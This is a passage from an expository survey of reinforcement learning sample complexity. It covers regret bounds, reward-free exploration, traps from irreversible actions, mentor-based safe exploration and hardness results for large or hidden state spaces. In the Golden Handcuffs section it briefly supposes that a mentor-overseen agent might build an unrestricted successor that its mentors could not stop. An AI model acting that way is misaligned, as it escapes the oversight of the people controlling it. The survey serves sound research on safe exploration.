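min(√(SAH³K), HK)

for every number of episodes K, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound, so there is no minimum sample size. HK is the most that any agent can lose, since an episode pays at most H. The two terms are equal at K = SAH, which is 160 episodes for the lock and 100,000 for the larger example. With fewer episodes than that, no algorithm can promise to avoid a loss of order HK in every environment.

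The modification limits how often the agent updates its estimates. MVP re-estimates a combination only when its count reaches a power of two, at most 20 times in a million episodes. The estimated transitions and values come from the same data, so their errors can reinforce each other. Zhang and colleagues rule this out separately for each possible schedule of updates, and infrequent updates help the proof by reducing the number of schedules. If the model changed after every episode, that number would grow exponentially with K. Chen and colleagues add that infrequent updates are also useful in practice because deploying a new policy can be expensive.

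Nobody has yet proved a similar result without burn-in for discounted problems, or for episodic problems where the transition function is the same at every step. It is also unknown whether UCB-VI needs its long burn-in or whether the existing proofs are too weak to show otherwise.

### From regret to one good policy

Dividing the regret bound by K gives an average shortfall of √(SAH³/K) per episode. This equals ε when

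K = SAH³/ε².

For the lock with ε = 0.5, this is 4 × 64,000/0.25, or about a million episodes (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors), compared with 10¹² for random play.

To turn the average into a PAC guarantee, the learner picks one of its K policies at random, as described earlier. At 95% confidence, Markov's inequality only limits that policy's shortfall to 20 times the average, and making up for that would take 400 times as many episodes. Drawing five policies, running each for a while and keeping the best takes fewer episodes. Each draw has at least an even chance of a shortfall within twice the average, so the chance that all five exceed that limit is at most 1 in 32.

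Each episode contains H transitions, so the total number of transitions is of order SAH⁴/ε². A learner with simulator access needs the same order for this kind of problem, so having to reach states before sampling them doesn't change the order in the worst case. The exploring agent's guarantee is slightly weaker because it covers only episodes that begin in the usual way. The agent may learn nothing about states it cannot reach, but it doesn't need to know about them to act well in those episodes.

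Constants and logarithms matter a lot here. Zhang and colleagues' bound has the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the square root. With δ = 0.05, natural logarithms and a constant of 1, this raises the million episodes for the lock to about 10¹⁴, a hundred times as many as random play needs. With 60 steps instead of 40, the guarantee needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ episodes and random play about 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows that the number of episodes needed to explore does not have to grow exponentially, but its bound is a poor estimate of how long a particular lock takes to open.

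The general bound is also far higher than the lock requires because it allows for rewards at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove a second bound that depends on the optimal policy's total reward, which is only 1 here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is about 26,000 episodes.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Developers often adjust a reward function several times before the agent behaves as they want. If the agent explores again after every change, it repeats much of its work. Jin and colleagues therefore split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes without seeing any rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must find a good policy from the data it has already collected. The guarantee must hold for all reward functions at once.

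For each state and step, the algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an ordinary exploration algorithm with that reward. This produces a collection of policies that together can reach every state worth reaching. The agent then runs policies chosen at random from this collection and counts the transitions to build a model. Whenever it is given a reward function, it plans with that model.

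Some states are so hard to reach that the agent cannot collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy reaches at a given step with probability above ε/(2SH²). With S = 100 states, H = 100 steps and an allowed error of ε = 10, the threshold is 5 in a million. There are 10,000 combinations of state and step, so the agent enters an ignored one in at most 5% of episodes. Even if it loses all 100 units of reward each time, the average loss is at most 5, which is half the allowed error.

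The exploration data cover all policies well for states above the threshold. If some policy reaches such a state and takes a given action there with probability p, that state-action pair appears in the data with probability at least p/(2SAH). A fixed dataset collected by someone else may not have this coverage.

This increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S. The first algorithm needed S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks, and Ménard and colleagues later reduced this to order S²AH³/ε². In the example with 100 states, that means 10⁹ episodes, compared with 10⁷ for a single reward function.

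Jin and colleagues also proved that the S² factor is unavoidable. In their example, every action in a certain state leads to one of many end states with almost equal probabilities, which differ slightly from action to action. A reward function might reward any set of end states, and the best action is the one most likely to reach that set. To be ready for every possible set, the agent has to learn each action's whole pattern of probabilities, which takes a number of trials proportional to the number of end states. The full example contains about S such starting states, which gives the second factor of S.

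### A list of reward functions

Often the developers have a limited number of goals in mind, such as speed, safety and low energy use. Learning a separate policy for each of M reward functions would multiply the cost by M. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, show that an agent with the whole list in advance needs only order

SAH³ log M / ε²

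episodes to find an ε-optimal policy for every reward function on it, again with no burn-in cost. For a thousand reward functions, the extra factor is about 7.

The saving is possible because all the reward functions share the same transitions. The agent keeps one set of counts and uses it to compute an optimistic value and a policy for each reward function. In each episode it picks a reward function at random and follows that function's policy. From time to time it replays its recent policies to collect fresh samples, which it uses only to estimate conservatively how good each policy is. If the optimistic and conservative estimates for a reward function are far apart, the agent still has much to learn about it and picks it more often.

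Chen and Zhang tested this on small random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. When they made the list 32 times longer, from 4 reward functions to 128, the number of episodes needed for an average worst-case error of 0.1 grew by a factor of about 2.5, from about 1,240 to 3,153. Their method needed the fewest episodes at 10 of the 11 list lengths they tried, but a competing method did better with 96 reward functions. These environments are much easier to explore than a lock, because every action can lead to every state.

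When the list is long enough that log M reaches S, the formula becomes S²AH³/ε², the amount of data needed for reward-free exploration. Chen and Zhang's lower bound contains the smaller of log M and S, so no algorithm can avoid the increase up to that point. Longer lists require no more data, because the agent can prepare for every possible reward function instead.

With 100 states, log M reaches S at about 10⁴³ reward functions. No one would write out such a list, but a simple description can imply one long enough to bring back most of the extra exploration. If each state is either desirable or not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, a number whose logarithm is 69. Preparing for all of them takes 69 times as much exploration as preparing for one, compared with 100 times for preparing for any reward function at all.

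Whether the agent sees the list before exploring matters less. Jin and colleagues asked whether a single hidden reward function could require as many episodes as all of them together. Later work showed that it does not, provided the list does not depend on the agent's data. The leading term is still SAH³ log M/ε², but the best result for hidden lists, by Ridel and Cohen in 2026, has an additional term of order S²AH⁴/ε, up to logarithms. In the example with 100 states and ε = 10, this term alone is 10¹² episodes. Whether an algorithm can avoid it is an open question.

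### The need to start over

Every episodic result above assumes that the agent can start over after each episode. A wrong choice in the lock ruins at most the rest of that episode, so the agent can safely try everything. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online bibliography, sorts the early literature by this kind of assumption, with separate lists for simulator access, runs with resets and a single unbroken run.

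In a single run without resets, the agent can return to earlier states only through its own actions. The regret bound for UCRL2 requires a communicating environment and grows with the diameter. The guarantees for R-max and its successors don't explicitly require that the agent be able to return, but they measure success differently. Szita and Szepesvári, for instance, count the steps at which the agent does worse than the best it could still do from its current state. Once a robot has permanently locked itself into the dock, no policy can do better from there, so none of its later steps count as mistakes.

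## When mistakes cannot be undone

Suppose a robot faces two buttons that it has never pressed. One permanently sets its reward to 1 per step, and the other permanently sets it to 0. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which Hell is a trap like the dock with a latch.

In one version of this environment the left button leads to Heaven, and in the other the right button does. Until the robot presses a button, it sees the same thing in both versions, so it presses left with the same probability p in both. Over T steps, its expected loss is (1 − p)T if left leads to Heaven and pT if right does. These add up to T, so in at least one version the robot's expected loss is at least T/2, half the available reward, however long the run lasts.

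A safe third button that pays 0.5 per step does not help. If the robot presses it t times and then guesses, it loses t/2 when the guess is right and t/2 + (T − t) when it is wrong, and these two losses again add up to T. So without help, no agent can learn a class of environments that contains both versions.

A robot that tries the worse of two slot machines loses one play and can then switch. The robot in Hell also learns that it chose wrongly, but it can no longer use that information.

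A world model that leaves out too much can create a similar problem. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes planners that predict only the average next situation. Suppose a shortcut takes 20 steps of a 100-step episode and a detour takes 28. The shortcut is safe in one environment and leaves the agent stuck 20% of the time in another, but the average prediction is the same, so the planner has to make the same choice in both. If it takes the detour, it wastes 8 steps in the safe environment. If it takes the shortcut, it averages 36 steps in the dangerous one (counting a stuck episode as 100), 8 more than the detour.

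### What the usual assumptions give up

Assuming resets or a communicating environment rules out Hell, so guarantees that rely on either assumption do not cover environments with traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider such assumptions more serious than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for environments where every state is reachable may fail catastrophically if some are not. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter.

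Sometimes a person can reset the environment. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm that has pushed an object out of reach can call someone to put it back. This works only for damage that people can repair.

Another approach is to tell the agent in advance what is safe. An agent given a complete list of forbidden actions doesn't need to learn by trial which actions are dangerous, but someone has to know enough to write the list. A weaker requirement is to know one policy whose expected damage is below the allowed limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05 per episode, the safe policy causes 0.03, and no episode can cause more than 1. The agent can then explore freely in 2% of episodes and stay within the limit. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that such methods generally need both this margin and a cap on damage. There is no cap when a single error can be arbitrarily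 bad.

### Regret from the present situation onwards

One can also change the measure and compare the agent at each moment only with the best policy from its current situation, as in the guarantees for R-max. An agent in Hell then has no further regret.

Asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011, is a demanding standard of this kind. Its strong form requires the agent's shortfall from the best policy available from its current situation to shrink to zero in every computable environment, meaning one that a computer program could simulate. Assuming that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

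The agent can never rule out that some neglected sequence of actions has become rewarding, so it has to keep trying all of them. If each attempt at a dangerous sequence carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts. The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, and it is a good reason not to require that. It doesn't say how long destruction takes.

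Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or program that can choose actions for it. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. However, Plaut and colleagues classify this as a guarantee that counts reward only from the present situation onwards.

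### A mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy proved a regret bound that includes the full loss from traps. At each step the agent can act itself or delegate to a mentor and watch what the mentor does. The agent knows the reward function and starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the transition function and the mentor's behaviour.

The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, and it takes a long-term optimal action with at least some fixed probability. The algorithm then works as follows:

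1. Pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check the hypotheses that remain. If the mentor would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps.
3. If the action fails this check, delegate the step.
4. Update the probabilities after every step and discard hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

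In Heaven or Hell, neither button passes the check, so the robot delegates to the mentor, who presses left. The mentor would never have pressed left if it led to Hell, so the robot discards that hypothesis, which solves the problem after a single delegation.

The agent can become much better at the task than the mentor. If all actions are harmless, a mentor who chooses at random meets both conditions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier result that required a much stronger condition, that the mentor's most likely action was always the optimal one.

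The bound on total loss grows as the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. A horizon of 10⁸ steps gives a loss bound of 10⁶, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations. These figures leave out some large factors. The loss bound is also proportional to N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses it stays below 10% of the maximum only for horizons of at least 10¹⁶ steps, even if every other factor is 1.

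The condition that the mentor never enters a trap is also hard to check. A person may know which everyday actions are harmless, but an agent that plans differently from people can reach situations that no person has experienced.

### When no state comes up twice

If the number of states is finite, an agent can eventually ask about every one. Real agents rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, so they have to judge which earlier answers still apply.

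Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied the chance of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe. A low average risk is not enough, since a 0.01% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking a mentor for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if similar situations call for similar actions. To avoid this result, they also assumed that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm can learn from examples.

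Plaut, Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell extended this work from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They treat each state as a point in n-dimensional space. Their similarity assumption, local generalization, is that if an agent in state s copies what the mentor did in state s′, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's choice in s by at most a constant times the distance between s and s′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent doesn't need to know the constant, but it must be able to measure distances to earlier states.

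The proof has three steps, which they call reductions because each one turns a harder problem into an easier one:

1. They start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. For a learnable class, its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. If it sees the answer at only k of the T steps, chosen at random, the bound on its mistakes rises by a factor of about T/k.
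2. Before taking the predicted action, the agent looks for an earlier state in which the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is too far away, the agent asks. Any mistake that remains therefore happens close to a state where the action was right, which limits the harm.
3. With suitable settings, the total harm over the run shrinks to zero as T grows. The agent then reaches much the same states as the mentor would have, and its regret is at most about T times the total harm.

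Regret here compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends in Hell, every later step counts as a loss.

Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. This grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step and the share of steps with a question both fall towards zero. Without constants and logarithms, both equal T^(−1/(2n+2)):

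| Dimensions | Loss per step, and share of steps with a question, after a billion steps | Steps needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 3% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 39% | 10²² |
| 100 | 90% | 10²⁰² |

In practice the guarantee is useful only if a few numbers are enough to describe a situation, because the agent needs examples from all over an n-dimensional space. Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent for the same reason, even though it assumes that every error is recoverable, so traps are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar states. Their agent never uses the rewards it receives, so the theorem guarantees only that it will do about as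 well as the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can do better.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

Some agents may not have a mentor. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can always abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy is known to be good in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations get farther from that one.

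They proved two impossibility results. First, an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of new situations from the familiar one is infinite, which can happen when extreme cases are common enough. Second, caution can also fail. Suppose every situation in a run of T steps lies at distance T, and committing might either give a reward of 1 every time or cause a loss proportional to T. As in Heaven or Hell, an agent that never commits misses a total reward of T in the good case, and an agent that commits even once loses an amount proportional to T in the bad case.

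The algorithm draws a boundary at distance ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps, and always abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. If situations come independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than T. It has one term of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), up to logarithms, and another equal to T times the probability of a situation beyond the boundary.

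This model has no true traps. A very large loss can ruin a run of a given length, but a long enough run would make up for it. The model also requires that abstaining always be safe. That holds for a diagnostic program that can decline to give an opinion, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

### Leaving it to the prior

One reply to Heaven or Hell is that an agent doesn't need a guarantee. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each version of the environment, and chooses the button with the higher expected reward. If it gives a 90% probability to Heaven being on the left, pressing left is its best choice given its beliefs. Treating the two versions as one environment, in which a coin toss decides which button is which, can even remove the regret. The best policy then reaches Heaven only half the time, so an agent that guesses has no regret.

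This is a reasonable way to decide, but it doesn't guarantee a good result in the agent's actual environment. If Heaven is on the right, the agent goes to Hell, and its prior determined this before the agent had any data. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contrasts this with prediction. A predictor whose prior covers every computable sequence makes only a limited number of errors on any one of them, because it sees the next item whatever it predicted, whereas what an agent sees depends on its actions.

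A prior can also make an agent too cautious. Leike and Hutter show how to build one that keeps an agent on almost any policy, however mediocre. Suppose the prior favors, by ten to one over the normal world, a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after any deviation. The two worlds produce the same observations while the agent complies, so the odds never change. The agent expects at most 1/11 of the maximum reward from deviating, so it sticks to a policy that yields a tenth of the maximum and never finds out that the danger is imaginary. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem "Bayesian paranoia". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the result to agents that are part of the world they model. Such an agent may treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a low-reward universe.

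Nobody would choose that prior on purpose, and a prior based on what people already know about the world could help the agent avoid many real traps. But the agent's safety would then depend on that knowledge being right, so this is another way of assuming prior knowledge.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately use this kind of caution and add mentors to compensate for it. Their agent considers every computable environment. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a huge penalty, say −1,000 per step. After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers the penalty unlikely in familiar circumstances. When something new happens, the penalty becomes more plausible again, because in some of the environments the agent considers, that event triggers it.

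A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value, as a discounted average per step, falls to −1 or below. If the penalty is 1,000, a 0.2% probability that a permanent penalty has begun is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. A random takeover begins at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. For γ = 0.99, the probability at the millionth step is 1% and a takeover lasts 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. This share falls to about 26% around the billionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

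Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent does about as well as the best mentor would from the same situation. This guarantee does not count the loss from an earlier trap. A separate theorem covers traps by showing that, if the penalty is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a catastrophe of a given kind before a mentor does. The required penalty doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the catastrophe. For a 100-bit program, it is about 10³⁰ times an unknown constant.

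Large penalties weaken the guarantee of good performance, because its bound grows with the square of the penalty. Even with a penalty of 1,000, the bound is uninformative for runs shorter than about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

The agent is also not computable, so any real version would have to approximate it. Since it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

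## Hidden states and very large state spaces

A camera with 100 × 100 black-and-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰¹⁰ different images. If a robot treats each image as a state, a bound proportional to the number of states, S, is useless in practice, and the robot's table of counts would stay almost empty. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) points out that in problems of this size, the agent never comes near most states during learning.

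The image may also leave out something important, such as the battery level or what is behind a door. This is a separate problem, because hidden states can make learning infeasible even when there are only two of them.

### A lock without a display

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. At each step the agent instead receives one of O possible observations, with probabilities that depend on the state. The best action may then depend on everything the agent has seen so far. For example, a robot in a corridor of identical doors has to remember how many it has passed.

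In the 40-step combination lock, the agent could see whether it was on track, so optimistic exploration opened the lock by episode 159. If everything instead looks the same until the episode ends, a failed episode rules out only one of the 2⁴⁰ sequences. Even an agent that never repeats a sequence then needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ episodes for a 50% chance of success, which would take 17 years at a thousand episodes per second. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) compares such a lock to a row of slot machines, with one machine for each sequence. The lock shows that every algorithm needs exponentially many episodes for some POMDPs (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*).

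### Observations that reveal a little

Even with an unreliable indicator, the agent doesn't need exponentially many episodes. Suppose a light is green 60% of the time when the agent is on track and 40% of the time when it is off track. To find the first action, the agent tries left in 335 episodes and checks whether the light that follows is green more than half the time. If not, it chooses right. It tests each later action the same way, starting every episode with the actions it has already found. By Hoeffding's inequality, 13,400 episodes are enough to find all 40 correct actions with 95% confidence. If the light is instead green 51% of the time on track and 49% off track, the method needs about 1.3 million episodes.

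Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a general condition. They put the observation probabilities in a matrix with one column per state, and ask how much the matrix can shrink a difference between states. In the example, the difference between being on track and off track is (1, −1), and the matrix shrinks this to (0.2, −0.2), a fifth of its original length. A POMDP is α-weakly revealing if, at every step, the matrix shrinks no vector to less than α times its original length. The value of α is 0.2 for the flickering light and 0 for the lock without a display.

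This requires more than a difference between every two states. Suppose the light is green 90% of the time in one state, 10% in a second and 50% in a third. The light is green as often in the third state as it is when the first two states are equally likely, so α is again 0.

Liu and colleagues analyse OMLE, an algorithm that applies optimism to whole models, as UCRL2 does. OMLE keeps every model that meets the condition and gives the data nearly as high a probability as the best-fitting model does. It then plays the best policy for the most favourable of these models. It finds an ε-optimal policy in poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α)/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The agent needs to know a lower bound on α in advance.

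When there are more states than possible observations, a single observation can never satisfy the condition. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider sequences of m observations, together with the actions between them. The bound then includes a polynomial in A^m, where A is the number of actions, and they prove that some problems require on the order of A^(m−1) samples. With two actions, A^(m−1) is 4 for m = 3 and about 500 million for m = 30.

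A small α also increases the number of samples that every algorithm needs. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) studies this increase with a lock behind a fully visible tree of choices. The lock makes the required number of samples depend on O and 1/α, and the tree adds a factor of HSA.

### Counting surprises instead of states

If the agent can see the state but almost never sees the same one twice, it has to generalise from other states. It can assume, for example, that the values belong to a certain class of functions, such as weighted sums of a few features. The bounds then depend on the complexity of that class instead of on S.

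One measure of complexity is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, defines a version of it as follows. Fix one function f in the class as the truth, and consider a sequence of inputs. An input is a surprise if some function g in the class satisfies two conditions:

- On all earlier inputs together, the squared differences between g and f add up to at most ε².
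- On the new input, g and f differ by more than ε.

The function g can differ from one input to the next. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence made up entirely of surprises, over all choices of f and all error levels of at least ε.

Suppose a delivery is worth 2 times its weight plus 3 times its distance, and the robot knows that the value is linear in these two features but doesn't know the coefficients. It first learns that a delivery with features (1, 0) is worth 2. It still doesn't know the coefficient for distance, so (0, 1) can surprise it. Once it learns that (0, 1) is worth 3, it can calculate the value of any other delivery, such as 23 for (4, 5), and nothing later can surprise it. With d features and exact observations, the longest sequence of surprises has length d, because each surprise must be linearly independent of the earlier inputs. Allowing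 small errors changes this length only by logarithmic factors. With S states and A actions, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair has dimension SA.

Roughly speaking, the eluder dimension limits how often an optimistic agent can make a large error, as the number of table entries did in the earlier proofs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The formula for tables is SAH³/ε², so the linear formula is smaller once SA exceeds d³H. With 10 features and 100 steps, the threshold is 100,000 state-action pairs.

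Some very simple classes have a large eluder dimension. If at most one of N rooms contains a charger, every room the robot checks can surprise it, so the dimension is N. An unknown cutoff on a continuous scale, such as the battery level at which to recharge, makes the dimension infinite, because levels ever closer to the cutoff can keep surprising the robot. Li proves that, for functions with two possible outputs, the dimension can become infinite only through these two patterns.

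### When linear values are not enough

Learning can take exponentially many samples even when the optimal values are linear in known features, although linear functions have a small eluder dimension. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proved this for environments with exponentially many actions. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) showed that learning can still take exponentially many samples when the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin.

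High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. In 1,000 dimensions, one can choose six million that are all within 15 degrees of perpendicular to one another. Any of them could correspond to the correct action, and the rewards can be set up so that a learner who tries one learns almost nothing about the rest.

The delivery example was easy because the robot observed the values directly. A reinforcement learner observes only a reward and a next state, so it must also estimate the next state's value. If that estimate lies outside the class, applying the Bellman equation again can increase the error.

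Theorists often exclude this by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires that updating any function in the class with the Bellman equation gives another function in the class. The assumption is awkward because a class that satisfies it can stop doing so when enlarged, and Li notes that adding a single function may be enough. A developer who adds features to make the class more realistic may therefore lose the guarantee.

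### Reach and information

Coverability is a property of the environment rather than of the values. At each step of an episode, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy in a given class reaches it. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest. If a new random image appears at every step whatever the agent does, coverability is at most the number of actions, A, however many images there are. It is large when different policies lead to entirely different states.

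Many applications have a part that the agent does not control. In Tetris, the player controls the board but not the next piece. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies this structure when the rewards are known, a simulator is available, and the uncontrolled part is drawn afresh at each step. With S controlled states, its algorithm needs on the order of S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples in advance and A/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples to choose an action in each new situation, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on how many uncontrolled situations are possible.

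The decision-estimation coefficient measures the trade-off between losing reward and gaining information. The learner starts with an estimated model and chooses a probability for each policy. An adversary then chooses the true environment to maximize the learner's expected loss minus a fixed multiple of the information gained, which is how much the resulting data differ from the estimated model's predictions. The coefficient is the smallest value to which the learner can limit this maximum by choosing the probabilities.

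For the lock without a display, the learner can try some sequences with higher probability than others, but the adversary can always choose a correct sequence that the learner tries with probability at most 1 in 2⁴⁰. The learner then loses almost the whole reward and learns almost nothing, so the coefficient stays close to 1 unless the weight on information is enormous.

According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, the decision-estimation coefficient gives a lower bound on the loss and determines how much an algorithm should explore. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) shows that the coefficient is exponentially large for environments with linear optimal values, which gives another proof of the negative result. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows the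 gap between the upper and lower bounds, but its upper bounds still include an extra factor for the difficulty of estimating the model.

### Competing with the best policy in a class

The results on generalisation so far assume that the values or the environment have a known form. Li studies agnostic policy learning, which drops this assumption. The learner receives a class of policies, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent, and must find one whose value is within ε of the best in the class. The class might not contain an optimal policy, so even a successful learner may end up with a poor policy.

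*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced spanning capacity to measure how hard agnostic reinforcement learning is for a given policy class. Spanning capacity is the largest number of state-action pairs that policies in the class can reach at a single step in any one deterministic environment. It depends only on the class and equals the coverability in the worst environment.

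Suppose a robot has a default action, and each policy in its class departs from the default in exactly one state. With a billion states, there are a billion policies. In a 40-step episode without randomness, the default path passes through only 40 states, so a departure in any other state has no effect. The policies can reach at most 41 state-action pairs at the last step, so the spanning capacity, C, is 41.

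With a simulator, C largely determines the number of samples. The learner simulates one outcome for every state-action pair that some policy in the class can reach. This takes at most HC samples and produces a tree on which it can test every policy. Averaging over enough trees gives a total of order

HC log(number of policies/δ) / ε².

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3.9 million samples for the robot, ignoring constants. Testing a billion policies separately would take about 2.4 × 10¹² episodes. A lower bound of order C log(1/δ)/ε² shows that no method can avoid the factor C.

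The robot's class is unusually easy. C is 2⁴⁰ for the class of all fixed sequences of 40 left-or-right choices, if there are enough states. Li shows that C can also grow exponentially with the horizon for linear policies.

A small C does not guarantee that an agent can learn from few episodes if every episode starts from the beginning. Li describes classes for which C is polynomial in H, but the agent needs at least a twentieth as many episodes as there are policies, up to a limit of 2^(H/3−3). Each episode takes place in one of 2^(2H) combination locks, so the agent almost never meets the same lock twice. With a simulator, it could return to one lock and keep trying to solve it.

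Li proves that learning becomes feasible again if C is small and every policy in the class differs from a small core set of policies in only a few states, as the robot's policies do. As of March 2026, *Question 5.1 on Online Agnostic Policy Learning* lists as open whether a small C alone guarantees that on the order of ε^(−log C) samples are enough, apart from other factors.

Low coverability does not help a policy learner in general either. Li constructs environments with a coverability of 2 in which the policy class contains an optimal policy, but learning takes exponentially many samples even with a simulator. Each environment is a combination lock in which the learner sees one of exponentially many images, whether it is on or off track. The off-track images far outnumber the on-track ones, so a learner that starts the simulator from random images almost never starts on track. A learner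 whose class contains the optimal value function can avoid needing exponentially many samples.

Li's thesis left open whether a better choice of starting states would solve the problem when the class contains an optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, August 2026) answered this using the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro. Learning can still take a number of episodes exponential in H, even if the agent can start episodes from a distribution that gives every state at least a quarter of the probability that any policy would give it.

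A stronger condition, which compares the starting distribution with the possible results of each individual action, reduces the number of samples needed to exponential in √H. The algorithm divides the episode into √H blocks and works backwards from the last one. Within each block it tries random actions, which multiplies the number of samples by A^√H. Errors grow only at the boundaries between blocks, so they are multiplied about √H times instead of H times. With 100 steps, two actions and a coverage factor of 8, the exponential part of the bound is still about 10²⁴.

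### Enough data but too much computation

The sample bounds in this section don't account for computing time. OMLE needs few samples in weakly revealing POMDPs, but it has to find the most promising of a vast number of models. Even if the agent knows the POMDP exactly, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Researchers generally expect such problems to require exponential time in the worst case.

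*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, 2022) considers environments with visible states, deterministic transitions and a fixed number of actions, where the optimal value of each state and state-action pair is linear in a small number of known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to learn these environments, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless NP = RP. This equality would mean that randomized algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

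The proof turns a logical formula into an environment of this kind. At most one assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. A computer can simulate the environment directly from the formula, so generating samples takes little computation, and a fast learning algorithm would provide a quick way to determine whether a satisfying assignment exists. Finding the answer may take a very long computation even though the formula determines it.

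*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result by showing that the computing time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the horizon, under a stronger assumption about how long such formulas take to solve.

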